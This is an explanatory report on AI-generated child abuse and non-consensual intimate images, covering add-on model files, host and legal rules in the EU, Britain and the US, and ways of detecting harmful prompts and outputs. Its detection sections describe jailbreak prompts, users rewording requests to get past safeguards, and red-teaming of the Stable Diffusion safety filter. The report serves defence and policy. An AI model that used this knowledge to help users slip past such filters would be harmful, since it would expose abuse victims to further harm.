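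A fairly small group made most of the files. Of the 2,804 people who had uploaded a celebrity model, about half (1,397) had uploaded only one. The others therefore uploaded 33,042 files, or 96 per cent of the total, and one person had uploaded 975. Hawkins and colleagues suggest that banning users could slow the supply.

But a banned file is easy to replace. Some makers needed only 20 photographs of a person, and one tutorial promised results in 15 minutes. Few made the files for money. Tips for the celebrity models totaled roughly $1,500, or about four cents a file.

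In the trade in models of abused children, the file is a much better target for the law than the prompt. According to the British government's factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, offenders make "significant profits" from selling models optimised for CSAM. The IWF found models of 128 named victims, and a prompt for one of these models might contain only a name.

### What the hosts changed

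At the end of 2024, the two sites had different rules. Hugging Face banned content published without the consent of the people shown, but the Oxford researchers still found almost 200 models of real people there. CivitAI banned suggestive images of real people on its pages but not the models that could make them. An uploader could comply by advertising such a model with a fully clothed portrait.

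CivitAI enforced its rules on depicting children more actively. The researchers found no models there for making photorealistic pictures of minors, and the site reported blocking 400 attempts to upload models optimised for CSAM. A host can apparently keep a kind of file off its site if it checks uploads instead of waiting for complaints.

In May 2025, CivitAI banned all models and images of real people under pressure from its payment processors. In July, it blocked visitors from Britain because of the Online Safety Act, the country's main law on harmful online content. The same month, 404 Media reported that users had re-uploaded more than 5,000 of the banned models to Hugging Face, about a seventh of the number the Oxford researchers had counted on CivitAI. The ban made the files harder to find, but people who had already downloaded them could upload them elsewhere.

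### The EU ban

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) aims at the system that makes the picture. It added two prohibitions to the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, and they have applied since 2 December 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026). They cover AI systems that generate or alter:

- realistic images, video, audio or similar material showing an identifiable person's intimate parts, or showing that person in sexually explicit activity, without their explicit consent
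- CSAM, including wholly synthetic material, unless national law permits it, for example for police work or safety testing.

A provider may not offer such a system if its purpose is to make this material, as with a "nudification" app that undresses people in photographs. The ban can also apply to a general-purpose system if the material is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome", users can get it without significant technical modification, and the system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards.

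Shared prompts can help show that a harmful output is "reproducible". One unusual result might not show that a system has a problem, but a prompt that works for many different people is good evidence that it does. The safeguards must also correct misuse that people observe or report. Someone who posts a working prompt may therefore help to put the provider under a duty to fix the system, whatever the legal status of the prompt itself.

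Council of the EU (2026) papers show that the negotiators wanted narrow wording so that the ban would not cover harmless systems. The ban on intimate material leaves out cartoons, pictures that show no intimate parts, and edits that only change the background of an existing nude image. Using a system is prohibited only if the user means to make the banned material. The AI Act also exempts people who use AI for purely personal reasons, so someone who runs a shared prompt at home would not break this ban, though they might break a national criminal law.

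It is less clear whether the ban covers add-on files. The AI Act treats a model as a component, which becomes a system only with further parts such as a user interface. A website with an "undress" button is plainly a system, but a LoRA posted as a file may not be, even if undressing people in images is its only use. For general-purpose systems, it is also unclear what counts as a "significant technical modification". Training a new LoRA might qualify, while loading a finished one, which can take a couple of clicks, might not. The Commission's draft guidelines are open for comment until 8 January 2027, according to Techkoll's *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026), a Swedish news report.

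The maximum fine is €35 million or 7 per cent of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Jarovsky (2026) points out in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* that the lower figure applies to small and medium-sized firms. A nudification site with a turnover of €1 million therefore risks at most €70,000, which its owners might treat as a cost of doing business.

A day after the ban began, nine of the ten most popular nudification websites were still accessible in the EU, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026). That is too soon to judge the law, but fines are hard to collect from many of these sites because they are small and operate from outside the EU.

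For that reason Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted and Ignored*, want duties for the businesses these sites depend on, such as payment companies, app stores, web hosts and domain registrars. They searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament. Eight members, all women, appeared in manipulated sexual images that were still online. Another 22 appeared on "gateway" pages, which put a link to a nudification tool beside the member's portrait or biography. These pages need not contain a fake image, because visitors can make one with the linked tool. Shultz and colleagues want the EU rules to cover such pages and the misuse of open-weight models.

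### Britain's rules on tools and hosts

Britain has banned nudification tools by making it a crime to make or supply a generator of fake intimate images. The ministers Hanson and Levitt (2026) write in a letter that the offence began as a response to an amendment from Baroness Bertin, and that the "thing" it refers to is "in practice a technological tool or service". This wording helps a defendant argue that a prompt is not a generator. An add-on file made to undress a particular woman fits the description much better, and unlike the EU ban, the offence doesn't require the file to be a complete system.

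The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* protects a company that stores such a file for a user, provided it did not know what the file was and removes it promptly after finding out. The exemption is fair to a host with millions of files, but it gives the host a reason not to inspect them closely. Files with uninformative names could stay online until somebody complains. If the company commits the offence with its directors' consent or connivance, they can be personally guilty too.

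A separate part of the Act makes it an offence to carry out certain internet activities, such as maintaining a site or controlling access to it, with intent to facilitate child sexual abuse. A service provider that doesn't know about the abuse commits no offence.

Neither the rules on tools nor the rules on sites deal with a general-purpose service that people misuse. Baroness Kidron proposed making providers of such services assess the risk that people could use them to create CSAM, but the proposal failed. A duty to assess risk would make it harder for a provider to justify doing nothing about a serious risk it had recorded, though it would not stop anyone from making an image.

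Some services may face a similar duty under Britain's rules on illegal online content. The Act is set to extend those rules to AI chatbots, according to MLex's *Online platforms, AI providers face tighter UK duties* (2026). The rules already require the services they cover to assess the risk of illegal content, but they would not help with a model that someone runs on a laptop.

### Why the Take It Down Act waits for publication

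The American Take It Down Act, signed in May 2025, makes it a crime to knowingly publish intimate images of an identifiable person without consent. The ban covers "digital forgeries", meaning fakes that a reasonable person could not tell from real pictures. Threatening to publish can also be a crime. Making a forgery without showing it to anyone is not an offence under the Act, and neither is supplying the model, add-on file or app that made it.

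The Act follows older state laws against "revenge porn". Those laws dealt mostly with real photographs, which the person shown had often agreed to or even taken. The wrong was in sharing them, so legislators banned that. Congress extended the same approach to fakes, although making a fake can be wrong even before anyone shares it.

Constitutional concerns probably also influenced lawmakers. Publishing a fake harms a particular person, which gives the government a strong reason to restrict it. A ban on private creation would raise the kind of objection that succeeded in *Anderegg*, and a ban on software would affect its lawful users.

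Since May 2026, websites and apps that mainly host users' content have had to remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request and make reasonable efforts to remove "known identical copies". That wording works badly for images that people regenerate instead of repost, because a new copy made on another graphics card may differ in many pixels. The victim might have to report that copy separately.

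The question of whether a prompt is an image can still arise under the Act, because its definition of an intimate image is based on the same federal definition of a "visual depiction" as the main CSAM offences. A prosecutor could try to argue that someone who posts a full set of generation parameters has published a forgery, but would meet the same objections as in a CSAM case.

### When a provider becomes an accomplice

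Criminal law might apply to the people behind a model even without a new ban. Mojica-Hanke, Goger and colleagues (2026) examined this under German law in *Criminal Liability of Generative Artificial Intelligence Providers*. Two prosecutors who specialise in cybercrime and two legal scholars separately assessed invented cases in which a user generates CSAM, then settled their differences in discussion.

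The user is the main offender in these cases. The provider may be guilty of aiding the offence, but only with intent, which can include knowing of the risk and accepting it. Carelessness is not enough. Only individuals can commit crimes in German law, so the accused would be a developer, a researcher or a company's legal representative, and not the company. Several features of the model and its release affect whether a court would find intent:

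| Factor | Effect on the provider's position |
|---|---|
| Safeguards | State-of-the-art safeguards make liability unlikely. Weak ones suggest that the provider accepted the risk. |
| Timing | For a downloaded model, the safeguards must be up to date at the moment of download. For a hosted model, they must be up to date at each request. |
| Stated purpose | Advertising nudity can help to prove intent. Advertising CSAM makes it clear. |
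| Later changes | Responsibility shifts mainly to whoever last modified the model. |
| Terms of use | A ban on CSAM gives no protection and may show that the provider foresaw the problem. |
| Location | Running the service from another country gives no guarantee against prosecution in Germany. |

The factor about later changes matters most for add-on files. Someone who trains a LoRA for abuse is closer to the crime than the company that released the original model, and the trainer's purpose is easier to prove. If a service lets users share prompts and results, its provider may also be liable for distributing CSAM when it knows that users are sharing such material and allows it.

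The point about terms of use is awkward because it could discourage a provider from stating a sensible rule. It makes more sense together with the first factor. A written ban proves that the provider knew of the risk, but good safeguards show that it did not simply accept that risk.

Other lawyers may disagree with this analysis of how the law might apply. Mojica-Hanke and colleagues knew of no pending criminal case against a provider of generative AI. They note that in 1998 a Munich court gave the head of CompuServe's German subsidiary a suspended two-year sentence because the internet provider's customers could access CSAM. A higher court overturned the conviction the following year.

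They advise offering models as hosted services where possible, since the provider can then update the safeguards or shut the model down. For researchers who publish weights, they suggest releasing a model in stages and using archives that allow removal. A model archived unchanged for 20 years would still have its original safeguards.

### Withdrawing a model that people already have

Withdrawing a model may achieve little, as Stable Diffusion 1.5 shows. In December 2023 the Stanford Internet Observatory reported finding CSAM in a dataset used to train such models. It recommended that people stop distributing any model based on version 1.5 that lacked safety measures. In August 2024 Runway, the company that had published version 1.5 on Hugging Face, deleted it from the site.

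After Runway deleted version 1.5, other users uploaded their copies of it again. Around January 2025, when Hawkins and colleagues wrote their study, the model still had more than 3 million downloads a month on Hugging Face. The deletion broke programs that fetched the model from its old address, but developers could fix them just by entering a new one. Even if every website had removed the model, old prompts and seeds would still have worked on copies people had already downloaded.

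Withdrawing a file works better when few people have downloaded it. The celebrity models on CivitAI averaged about 430 downloads each. A host that removes an add-on file on its first day may stop most of its spread, while one that waits a year for a complaint probably won't.

### Models with mostly lawful uses

The main objection to regulating general-purpose models is that most people use them lawfully. The Oxford figures give this some support. In the hand-labelled sample, about 90 per cent of the Stable Diffusion variants had names and descriptions that advertised neither sexual content nor a real person, compared with 69 per cent for the newer Flux family. If developers were held responsible for every misuse, a large company could pay for lawyers and monitoring, but a university group might stop publishing models.

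Cleaner training data would let developers keep publishing models while making abuse harder. The EU regulation lists data cleaning among the possible safeguards, along with training a model to refuse and filtering what it produces. Data cleaning is especially useful for open weights, because it still has an effect after a user switches off a separate filter. Removing CSAM from the data is not enough, since a model trained on ordinary pictures of children and adult pornography may combine the two. Thorn, an American child-safety organisation, therefore advises developers to keep those two kinds of material apart in training.

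Stability AI tried a broader version of this in November 2022, when it filtered sexual images out of the training data for Stable Diffusion 2.0. Many users complained about the model's pictures of people, and the company loosened the filter for version 2.1 a few weeks later. Version 1.5 remained available and, judging by its downloads, popular. Users can also train an add-on file to restore some of what a developer leaves out. Filtering the training data makes abuse harder, but mainly for people who don't already have an older model or a suitable add-on.

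Duties on hosts would cover the add-on files and leave the general models alone. Hawkins and colleagues propose that sites require evidence of consent before they accept a model of a real person. This would be a modest burden for someone who trains a LoRA on their own face, and none for someone who uploads a watercolour style. The rule would not affect private groups. Uploaders could also conceal whom a model depicts, though a file that nobody can find by the victim's name is less useful to a stranger who wants pictures of her.

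A rule limited to purpose-built tools, like Britain's, protects ordinary developers best but misses general-purpose services like Grok. The EU's test of foreseeable results and inadequate safeguards can apply to such services. It is reasonable to require adequate safeguards from a company that sees each request and can change its filters the same day. A developer who publishes weights has to add those safeguards before release, because later corrections reach only the people who choose to download them.

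## What can be matched when no file is sent?

A company that runs an image model can check each request before the model starts and check the picture before the user sees it. Checking the picture is better for finding copies of known images because it works whatever the user typed. A messaging app can check only the text, and neither kind of check covers a model running on the user's own computer.

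Matching prompt text is hard because many different prompts produce the same kind of output, and a list of known prompts misses most of them. The output also varies with the model and seed, so two people can type the same words and only one may get a harmful picture.

### Many prompts, one kind of output

Exact hash matching is the simplest way to recognise a known prompt. Software puts the text into a standard form, for instance with lowercase letters and single spaces, calculates its cryptographic hash and looks for that hash in a list. The company can hash the prompt alone or the full generation parameters. If it includes the seed, a match points to one particular picture, but if it leaves the seed out, it can also catch people who try the same prompt with other seeds.

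Matching the hashes of prompts catches people who copy and paste, which is how many jailbreak prompts spread, but it misses anyone who changes a word. For example, "A cat that holds a sign" and "A cat holding a sign" have completely different hashes.

SimHash is a more tolerant fingerprint that changes little when someone replaces a few words, much as a perceptual hash changes little when someone resizes a picture. In *BinaryShield*, Microsoft researchers Gill, Isak and Dressman (2025) tested it on jailbreak prompts and similar attacks from the collection by Shen and colleagues. They had a language model replace up to 20 words in each prompt with synonyms, or rewrite the prompt completely. The software then had to distinguish these pairs of originals and variants from pairs of unrelated harmless prompts.

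SimHash had an F1 score of 0.96 when 20 words had changed, but only 0.77 on the complete rewrites. F1 combines the share of real matches that the software finds with the share of its reported matches that are real, and a perfect score is 1.

The researchers' own system, BinaryShield, scored 0.99 and 0.94 on the same tests. It compares meanings by using an embedding, here a list of numbers that a model calculates for a whole text, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. The system makes a fingerprint in four steps:

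1. It replaces personal details, such as names and account numbers, with placeholders.
2. It converts the remaining text into an embedding, which has 768 numbers in the main tests.
3. It keeps only the sign of each number, writing 1 if the number is positive and 0 if not.
4. It flips some of these digits at random, so that the fingerprint gives away less about the original text.

A setting called α controls the last step. The chance of keeping a digit is

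*p* = *e*<sup>α</sup> / (*e*<sup>α</sup> + 1)

In most tests α was 2, so *p* was about 0.88 and the system flipped roughly 92 of the 768 digits. Software compares two fingerprints as it compares perceptual hashes, by counting the digits that differ. Two random fingerprints differ in about 384 digits, and in one test the best threshold for a match was 276.

Gill and colleagues also hid attack prompts among ordinary conversations in a log of 100,000 entries and searched for them by fingerprint. The right entry came first in 79.2 per cent of searches and among the first five in 92.9 per cent. Searching with the full embeddings did somewhat better, at 85.3 and 96.5 per cent, but took 38 times as long. All the prompts were in English, and a language model had written the variants, so people who reword prompts to avoid detection might be harder to catch.

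Instead of listing known prompts, a company can list the subjects it wants to block. *Latent Guard* (2024) did this for image models. It calculates an embedding *h*<sub>c</sub> for each banned concept *c* and an embedding *h*<sub>p</sub> for the prompt, adjusted to that concept, and blocks the prompt if, for any concept on the list,

*D*(*h*<sub>c</sub>, *h*<sub>p</sub>) < γ

*D* is the cosine distance, which is 0 when two embeddings point in the same direction and grows as the angle between them widens. γ is a threshold the company chooses. The method can catch new wording if it is close enough to a concept on the list.

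However, being close to a banned concept is weak evidence by itself. *PurifyGen* (2025) points out that an embedding can be close to both safe and unsafe concepts, or to neither. It therefore checks whether each word or part of a word is closer to a set of harmful concepts or to a set of harmless ones. In "a man gets killed", for example, only the last word relates to murder, and a system that represents the whole sentence as one embedding can lose that detail.

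Developers train a classifier on prompts that people have labelled harmful or harmless, and it estimates which group a new prompt belongs to. *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (2026) describes a classifier called HERALD, which follows how a language model's internal representation of a prompt changes from layer to layer. Its developers tested it with four language models on seven sets of harmless prompts. It wrongly flagged between 1.1 and 1.4 per cent of them on average, but the rate varied greatly with the type of prompt. HERALD flagged none of the coding or school mathematics problems, but it flagged between 2.9 and 6.1 per cent of a set of general instructions, depending on the model. A general-purpose service would probably see more false alarms than one for programmers.

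Classifiers can recognise new prompts of a familiar kind, but they may miss prompts that use slang, other languages or subjects that were rare in their training examples. They also can't distinguish a known prompt from a new one, since they only sort prompts by type.

People can also write the patterns themselves with NOVA, an open-source program modelled on YARA, the rule language that malware analysts use. A rule can combine three kinds of test. For the cat with the sign, it could check for the words "cat" and "sign", measure how close the prompt's meaning is to "an animal holding up a message", and ask a language model whether the user wants such a picture. The rule's author decides how close the meaning has to be.

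The word test takes little computing power and is easy to explain to a user whose request the service has refused, but it misses "kitten with a placard". The language model would probably catch that, though it is slower and can also make mistakes. Accuracy varies from rule to rule, so no single figure describes the method's accuracy. Written rules work better for a known trick with distinctive wording, such as the fixed prompts inside some malware, than for a subject that people can describe in many ways.

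### One prompt, different outputs

Even if two prompts are identical, their outputs may not match. The request "Zorvik on a beach" may produce a nonsense creature on one service and a picture of a real person on another that uses a particular add-on file. The requests to Grok were a few ordinary words, and the harm depended on the photograph above them.

A company that runs only one version of a model can reduce this uncertainty by recording which prompts produced harmful pictures. But this record goes out of date when the company updates the model, and another company can't assume the same prompts will produce harmful pictures on its own service. Testing a prompt once isn't enough either. Conde and colleagues warn that safety audits of generated images need to report the server's setup because it can change the result.

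This uncertainty also affects how researchers count mistakes. *InGuard* (2026) describes a system that checks the prompt, can steer the model towards a safer picture, and then checks the result. Its measure of harm to ordinary users counts harmless requests that the system blocks, or where it changes the picture so much that it no longer fits the prompt. The measure covers only requests where both the prompt and the original picture were safe, so blocking a risky-sounding prompt that would have produced a harmless picture doesn't count as a mistake.

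A provider that checks the finished output doesn't have to guess what a prompt will produce. Once its hosted model has made a picture, the provider can compare the picture's perceptual hash with those of known images before showing it to anyone. The hash depends only on the picture, so a near-duplicate of a listed image would have a similar hash even if the user typed the prompt in Finnish, used a learned embedding or chose another seed.

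Exact hashes are much less useful here because regenerated pictures often differ slightly. A perceptual hash should tolerate the small changes that batching made to SDXL's pictures, though Conde and colleagues didn't test one. It would be less reliable for Emu3.5, whose batched images ranged from nearly the same as the originals to almost entirely different.

Perceptual hashing misses equivalent outputs because it compares only how pictures look. If the model draws another cat in another room with the same words on its sign, about half the digits of the hash may differ from those of the listed picture, as they would for a picture of a bus. A threshold loose enough to match the second cat would also match the bus.

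Hash lists are also limited because analysts normally add an image only after somebody finds the file. If people shared only the prompt and seed, analysts might never see the image, and they would have to run the prompt to get its hash. *Synthetic Abuse, Real Consequences* (2026), an article from the US National Association of Attorneys General, says that federal law on CSAM has no exemption for research or testing. An analyst in the United States who generated an illegal image to list it could therefore be at legal risk.

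To catch equivalent outputs, the provider needs a classifier that judges what a picture shows. *Red-Teaming the Stable Diffusion Safety Filter* (2022) describes an early example, the filter supplied with the original Stable Diffusion. Before the user sees an image, the filter converts it into an embedding and compares this with 17 fixed embeddings, each representing a sensitive concept. If the image is too similar to any of them, the filter discards it. The filter also has a shorter list of special-care concepts, and an image close to one of those must pass a stricter test on all 17.

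Such a filter can block a picture that nobody has made before, which a hash list can't do. But it may also block innocent pictures, and it will miss harmful subjects that its concepts don't cover. Text needs the same approach, because a model can word dangerous instructions in countless ways and a list of known answers would rarely match.

Suppose again that a country has banned pictures of cats holding signs, and a provider has listed one such picture and its prompt. The table shows what each method would probably do with four requests.

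| Method | Same prompt, near-duplicate picture | Reworded prompt, near-duplicate picture | Reworded prompt, different cat with a sign | Same prompt, but the model leaves out the sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact fingerprint of the prompt | Caught | Missed | Missed | False alarm |
| Prompt embedding or classifier | Caught | Usually caught | Usually caught | False alarm |
| Written rule | Caught | Depends on the rule | Depends on the rule | False alarm |
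| Perceptual hash of the output | Usually caught | Usually caught | Missed | Usually no alarm |
| Output classifier | Usually caught | Usually caught | Usually caught | Usually no alarm |

The two output checks work best, but they run after the provider has paid for the computing and made the illegal picture, even if it exists only for a moment. Checking prompts first avoids some of that, so many systems check both prompts and outputs.

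### A hundred requests in 100 million

Requests for known harmful outputs are rare on a general-purpose service, and this makes even a small error rate expensive. Suppose that 100 out of 100 million requests seek a known harmful output. A detector catches 95 per cent of those and raises a false alarm on 0.1 per cent of the others:

- true alarms: 100 × 0.95 = 95
- false alarms: 99,999,900 × 0.001 ≈ 100,000

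Only about one alarm in 1,050 is real. At one minute each, a reviewer would need almost 1,700 hours to check them all, and nearly everyone whose request they read would have done nothing wrong.

If the detector raises a false alarm on only one harmless request in 10 million, it produces about 10 false alarms alongside the same 95 true ones. About nine in ten alarms are then real, so a company could reasonably act on them, and the reviewer finishes in under two hours.

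Published figures for fuzzy matching are far from that level. HERALD's average false-alarm rate of 1.1 to 1.4 per cent would mean more than a million false alarms. In BinaryShield's test on rewritten prompts, half the pairs were real matches. BinaryShield found 95 per cent of them, and 92 per cent of the matches it reported were correct, so it must have matched about 8 per cent of the unrelated pairs. At the same threshold, a service comparing 100 million requests with a single listed prompt could expect about 8 million false alarms. A stricter threshold would reduce that number but would miss more rewrites.

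A longer list produces more false alarms. Suppose each comparison between a harmless request and a listed prompt has a one-in-10-million chance of a false match. If the list has 10,000 prompts and the errors are independent, the chance of a false match for each request rises to about one in 1,000, which again results in 100,000 false alarms.

Exact matching can achieve a false-alarm rate of one in 10 million because two different texts practically never have the same cryptographic hash. False alarms occur when people innocently type a listed prompt. Someone is unlikely to type 60 particular words and a ten-digit seed by chance, but many people might type "a cat holding a sign". If one harmless request in a million used that prompt, listing it would raise 100 false alarms. The list should therefore contain only long, distinctive prompts or full sets of generation parameters. Even then, exact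 matching catches only requests that use the text unchanged, so it would catch 95 of the 100 requests only if 95 people pasted the text without editing it.

Fuzzy matching is more useful for choosing which requests deserve a second check. If the second check wrongly confirms only one in 10,000 of the first detector's false alarms, 100,000 false alarms would fall to 10. This works only if the two checks make different mistakes. A second classifier that reads the same prompt may wrongly flag the same innocent phrase, whereas a check on the picture uses different evidence.

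It is also hard to show that a detector is this accurate. A company would have to run it on about 30 million harmless requests without a false alarm to be 95 per cent confident that the detector's false-alarm rate is below one in 10 million. Test sets of a few thousand prompts are too small to show this, although a large provider could use its own traffic.

### What companies share with one another

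Companies and hotlines have shared hashes of known images for years, and they now share some prompts too, though apparently far fewer. The best figures come from Lantern, a programme that lets companies warn one another about child sexual exploitation. The Tech Coalition, an industry group, runs Lantern, which had 31 members by the end of 2025, including three financial institutions.

A company that finds abuse on its own service can send the others a "signal", such as a web address or the hash of an image. Tech Coalition's *Lantern transparency report 2025* counts 983,602 signals for the year:

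| Type of signal | Number in 2025 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Web addresses | 574,702 | 58% |
| Hashes | 369,230 | 38% |
| Keywords and generative AI prompts | 32,729 | 3% |
| Account information | 6,941 | 1% |

Members can therefore share prompts, but the count combines prompts with keywords, so the number of prompts could be anywhere from a few to many thousands. Members also labelled 5,641 signals as involving AI-generated or AI-altered material, up from 327 the year before. All 5,641 were web addresses, most often links to nudification services, and all came from social media companies. The Tech Coalition planned to recruit more companies that offer AI products in 2026 and to start a working group for them.

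Lantern doesn't block anything automatically. According to the consultancy BSR's assessment of the programme's effects on human rights, a member must review a signal by hand and establish that someone has broken that member's rules before acting on it. This is sensible for keywords and prompts, which can have innocent uses. But nobody can review every request to an image model while the user waits, so a provider that wanted to use shared prompts in real time would first have to test them and turn them into its own rules or fingerprints.

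AI companies also report prompts to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), the American hotline. Some reports concern people who typed requests for CSAM, and others concern people who uploaded known abuse images and asked a model to change them. In 2024, Google reported more than 600 cases in which hash matching had found apparent CSAM uploaded as part of a prompt, according to the National Association of Attorneys General. Hash matching worked in those cases because the prompts included a file, but it would not have recognised an innocent family photograph uploaded for the same purpose.

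NCMEC received about 4,700 reports linked to generative AI in 2023 and 400,000 in 2025, of which it considered more than 182,000 actionable. Each report covers one user's request. Adding a confirmed image to a shared hash list lets other companies look for copies of it, but a report to the hotline doesn't automatically give them a prompt to look for.

Sharing prompts more widely has drawbacks that sharing image hashes doesn't. A hash can't be turned back into a picture, but a leaked list of prompts would tell people what to type. A prompt may also contain a victim's name or something private about the user, who may have done nothing wrong. Hashing the prompts would hide long ones fairly well, but anyone with the list could uncover short ones by hashing guesses and looking for matches.

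BinaryShield is an attempt to get round this. Gill and colleagues imagined a company whose office assistant detects an attack but, under privacy rules, cannot show the user's text to the team behind the company's public chatbot. The assistant would instead send a fingerprint, and the chatbot's team would search its own logs for matches and report back only the number found. More random flipping protects the text better but makes the search less accurate. In a log of 50,000 entries, the correct one ranked first in 72.6 per cent of searches with α at 1.5, 44 per cent with α at 1 and none with α at 0.1. The researchers did not test whether somebody could reconstruct a prompt from its fingerprint, which a company would want to know before sharing any.

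Security researchers take a more open approach to jailbreak prompts and other attacks on AI systems. Nova Hunting, the project behind NOVA, publishes its detection rules for anyone to use and connects them with PromptIntel, a catalogue of such prompts. This helps small companies that couldn't collect enough examples themselves, but attackers can read the rules too. Open publication would be much harder to defend for prompts that produce CSAM.

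### Prompts and seeds as evidence

Police can use generation parameters without any of these detectors once they have a person's computer. On 22 June 2024, a customer in a coffee shop in Springfield, Missouri, reported that a man was using the shop's internet connection to try to make CSAM with AI. Officers seized Jeremy Koppenhaver's laptop, and investigators found CSAM showing real children and obscene AI-generated images on it.

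Data from the AI-generated images showed that Koppenhaver had used an AI image website to depict female celebrities as children being abused, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Jury Convicts Springfield Man of Receiving Child Pornography* (2026). The laptop also held records of web searches for child pornography. On 2 June 2026, a federal jury convicted Koppenhaver of receiving child pornography and producing obscene images of child abuse.

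The department's account mentions no seed or message logs. The finished pictures were on the laptop, so prosecutors did not need to recreate them. The data helped by connecting the pictures to a particular tool and showing whom Koppenhaver had meant them to depict.

Prompts can provide similar evidence of intent. The U.S. Department of Justice reported that prosecutors at a federal trial in Ohio in February 2026 presented evidence that Cody Prater had used a text-to-image program to turn written prompts into realistic pictures of child abuse. In the Anderegg case, which has not gone to trial, the department says that evidence from the defendant's devices revealed the specific, sexually explicit prompts used to make the images. If a prompt asks for a child, the person who typed it can hardly claim that the model made the figure look young by accident. Messages, such as those Anderegg allegedly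 sent on Instagram, can add to the evidence of intent.

A prompt stored in an image file doesn't prove who typed it, because anyone who downloads the image may get the prompt with it. Investigators can look for other traces, such as the image program's history, the model on the suspect's disk, or the provider's record of which account sent the request and when. Such records may now last longer for requests that an American provider reports to NCMEC, because the REPORT Act of 2024 extended how long companies must keep the data.

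If investigators rerun the parameters and the result matches the picture pixel for pixel, the parameters almost certainly produced it, though the suspect could still have received both from someone else. A mismatch is much weaker evidence that they did not. If the model is hosted, the provider may have retired the version that made the picture, and only its records could then connect the prompt with the image.

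## Should a model recognise requests that reproduce known harmful outputs?

Where it can, a hosted service should recognise requests that reproduce known harmful outputs, mainly by checking the finished picture, with a short list of distinctive prompts as a supplement. Training the model to refuse listed prompts is harder to justify, because nobody can easily read or correct what a model has learned. The provider's response to a match also matters a lot, because a wrong report to the police could seriously harm an innocent user, who would lose very little from a wrongly refused picture.

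### Model, filter or account history

Developers can train the model itself to recognise these requests. They train a language model on many examples of harmful requests followed by refusals, until it refuses similar ones. An image model can't produce text, so developers either have a language model read the prompt first or adjust the image model's weights until the prompt produces a different picture.

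A filter is a separate program that compares the prompt or the finished picture with a list and stops the request if it finds a match. The model needs no retraining and never receives the list.

The provider can also look at an account's activity over time. A single request for "a cat holding a sign" is not suspicious, but a user who sends it 200 times in an evening, changing a word after each refusal, may be trying to get round a safeguard. OpenAI's *Protecting Children in the Age of Generative AI* (2026), a set of policy proposals, recommends looking for such "repeated probing" and responding by slowing the user down or passing the case to a person. This is harder when the requests come through another company's app, so OpenAI's *Build with child safety in mind* suggests that developers attach a safety identifier, a code for each user, to the requests they send.

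| Design | Who can update it | Who can inspect it | What a user can appeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own training | The developer, by training it again. With open weights, users can also undo the training. | Nobody can read the rules directly. Outsiders can only try prompts. | A refusal, though the developer can seldom correct just one |
| A filter with a list | Whoever keeps the list, within minutes | The keeper and any auditor the keeper admits | A single entry, if the provider discloses which one matched |
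| Account history | The provider's safety staff | The provider, and sometimes a court | A ban or limit, using the account's own record as evidence |

The checking procedure for image hash lists could also be used for a prompt list. According to NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report*, analysts at the American hotline review a file at least three times before adding its hash to the list they share. By the end of 2025, 78 companies were using that list, which held more than 12.1 million hashes. Reviewing prompts would be harder, because an analyst can see what a picture shows but needs the model version, and often the seed, to know what a prompt produces.

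Appeals also conflict with secrecy. If a provider tells a user that a prompt is on a list of prompts for illegal pictures, an offender learns that the prompt is worth trying elsewhere. If the provider gives no reason, an innocent user can't dispute the entry. A provider could show everyone the same refusal and let an independent reviewer see the entry when someone appeals.

### Why recognise them at all?

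The strongest reason for a model to recognise these requests is the harm to people in known images. NCMEC describes one child whose abuse images have circulated for 20 years and have appeared more than 1.4 million times in the files it receives. *AI Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* counts the revictimisation of known survivors among the harms of AI-made imagery. It makes no difference to a survivor whether a stranger copied the picture or generated it. The argument is weaker for pictures of people who don't exist, where the case for recognition depends on other harms, such as the use of these pictures to groom children.

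British law on intimate images of adults covers more than exact copies. Since 29 June 2026, section 100 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* has required services that host users' content to have systems for taking down a reported image within 48 hours. The duty extends to anything the service identifies as "the same, or substantially the same", which could include a regenerated near-duplicate. The American rule covers only "known identical copies". In both countries, the victim has to find the picture and report it first. A generator that recognised the picture while making it could spare the victim from having to do so.

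Some prompts also look harmless but aren't, such as many in the I2P test set and those that use a made-up name to trigger an add-on file. The best argument for keeping a list of prompts as well as a classifier is that the list can record that a prompt produced an illegal picture on a particular model version, which the wording alone doesn't show.

A list is also quick to change. A provider can add an entry the day it learns of a prompt, and can remove a mistaken entry just as quickly. Retraining a model takes longer, and the developer then has to check that the new training hasn't damaged the model's other behaviour.

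Whether to check the prompt or the picture depends partly on when the harm occurs. Pfefferkorn and Meinhardt argue in *Direct disclosure has limited impact on AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* that CSAM causes harm as soon as it exists, while other synthetic content causes harm only when somebody shares it. On that view, checking the finished picture happens slightly too late. But a picture deleted within a second, before anyone sees it, surely harms the child far less than one that somebody keeps. The law may still treat the two alike, which gives a provider a reason to block the clearest prompts before the model runs.

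### Objections to a list of prompts

A serious objection to keeping a list of prompts and seeds known to produce harmful outputs is that, if it leaked, people could use it to reproduce them. The risk is smaller for a hosted model whose provider uses the list, because that provider already blocks every prompt on it, but the prompts may work for years on other services and on downloaded models. A list for open-weight models would therefore be the most damaging if leaked, and also the least useful, because users can switch the filter off. Providers could hash the long prompts and leave out the seeds, or avoid much of the problem by listing hashes of images instead.

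Outsiders could also discover entries without a leak, by submitting guesses and noting which ones the service refuses. Limiting repeated requests would slow them down, as would giving listed prompts the same refusal as other blocked requests.

Training a model on the list may also teach it the content it is supposed to avoid. Developers can reduce this risk by pairing each prompt with a refusal or a harmless picture, and never with the illegal one. But a language model can memorise training text, so a user might get it to reproduce some of the prompts. The risk is greater if the developer publishes the weights, because anyone can then search for the prompts for as long as they like. A separate filter avoids this by keeping the list out of the model.

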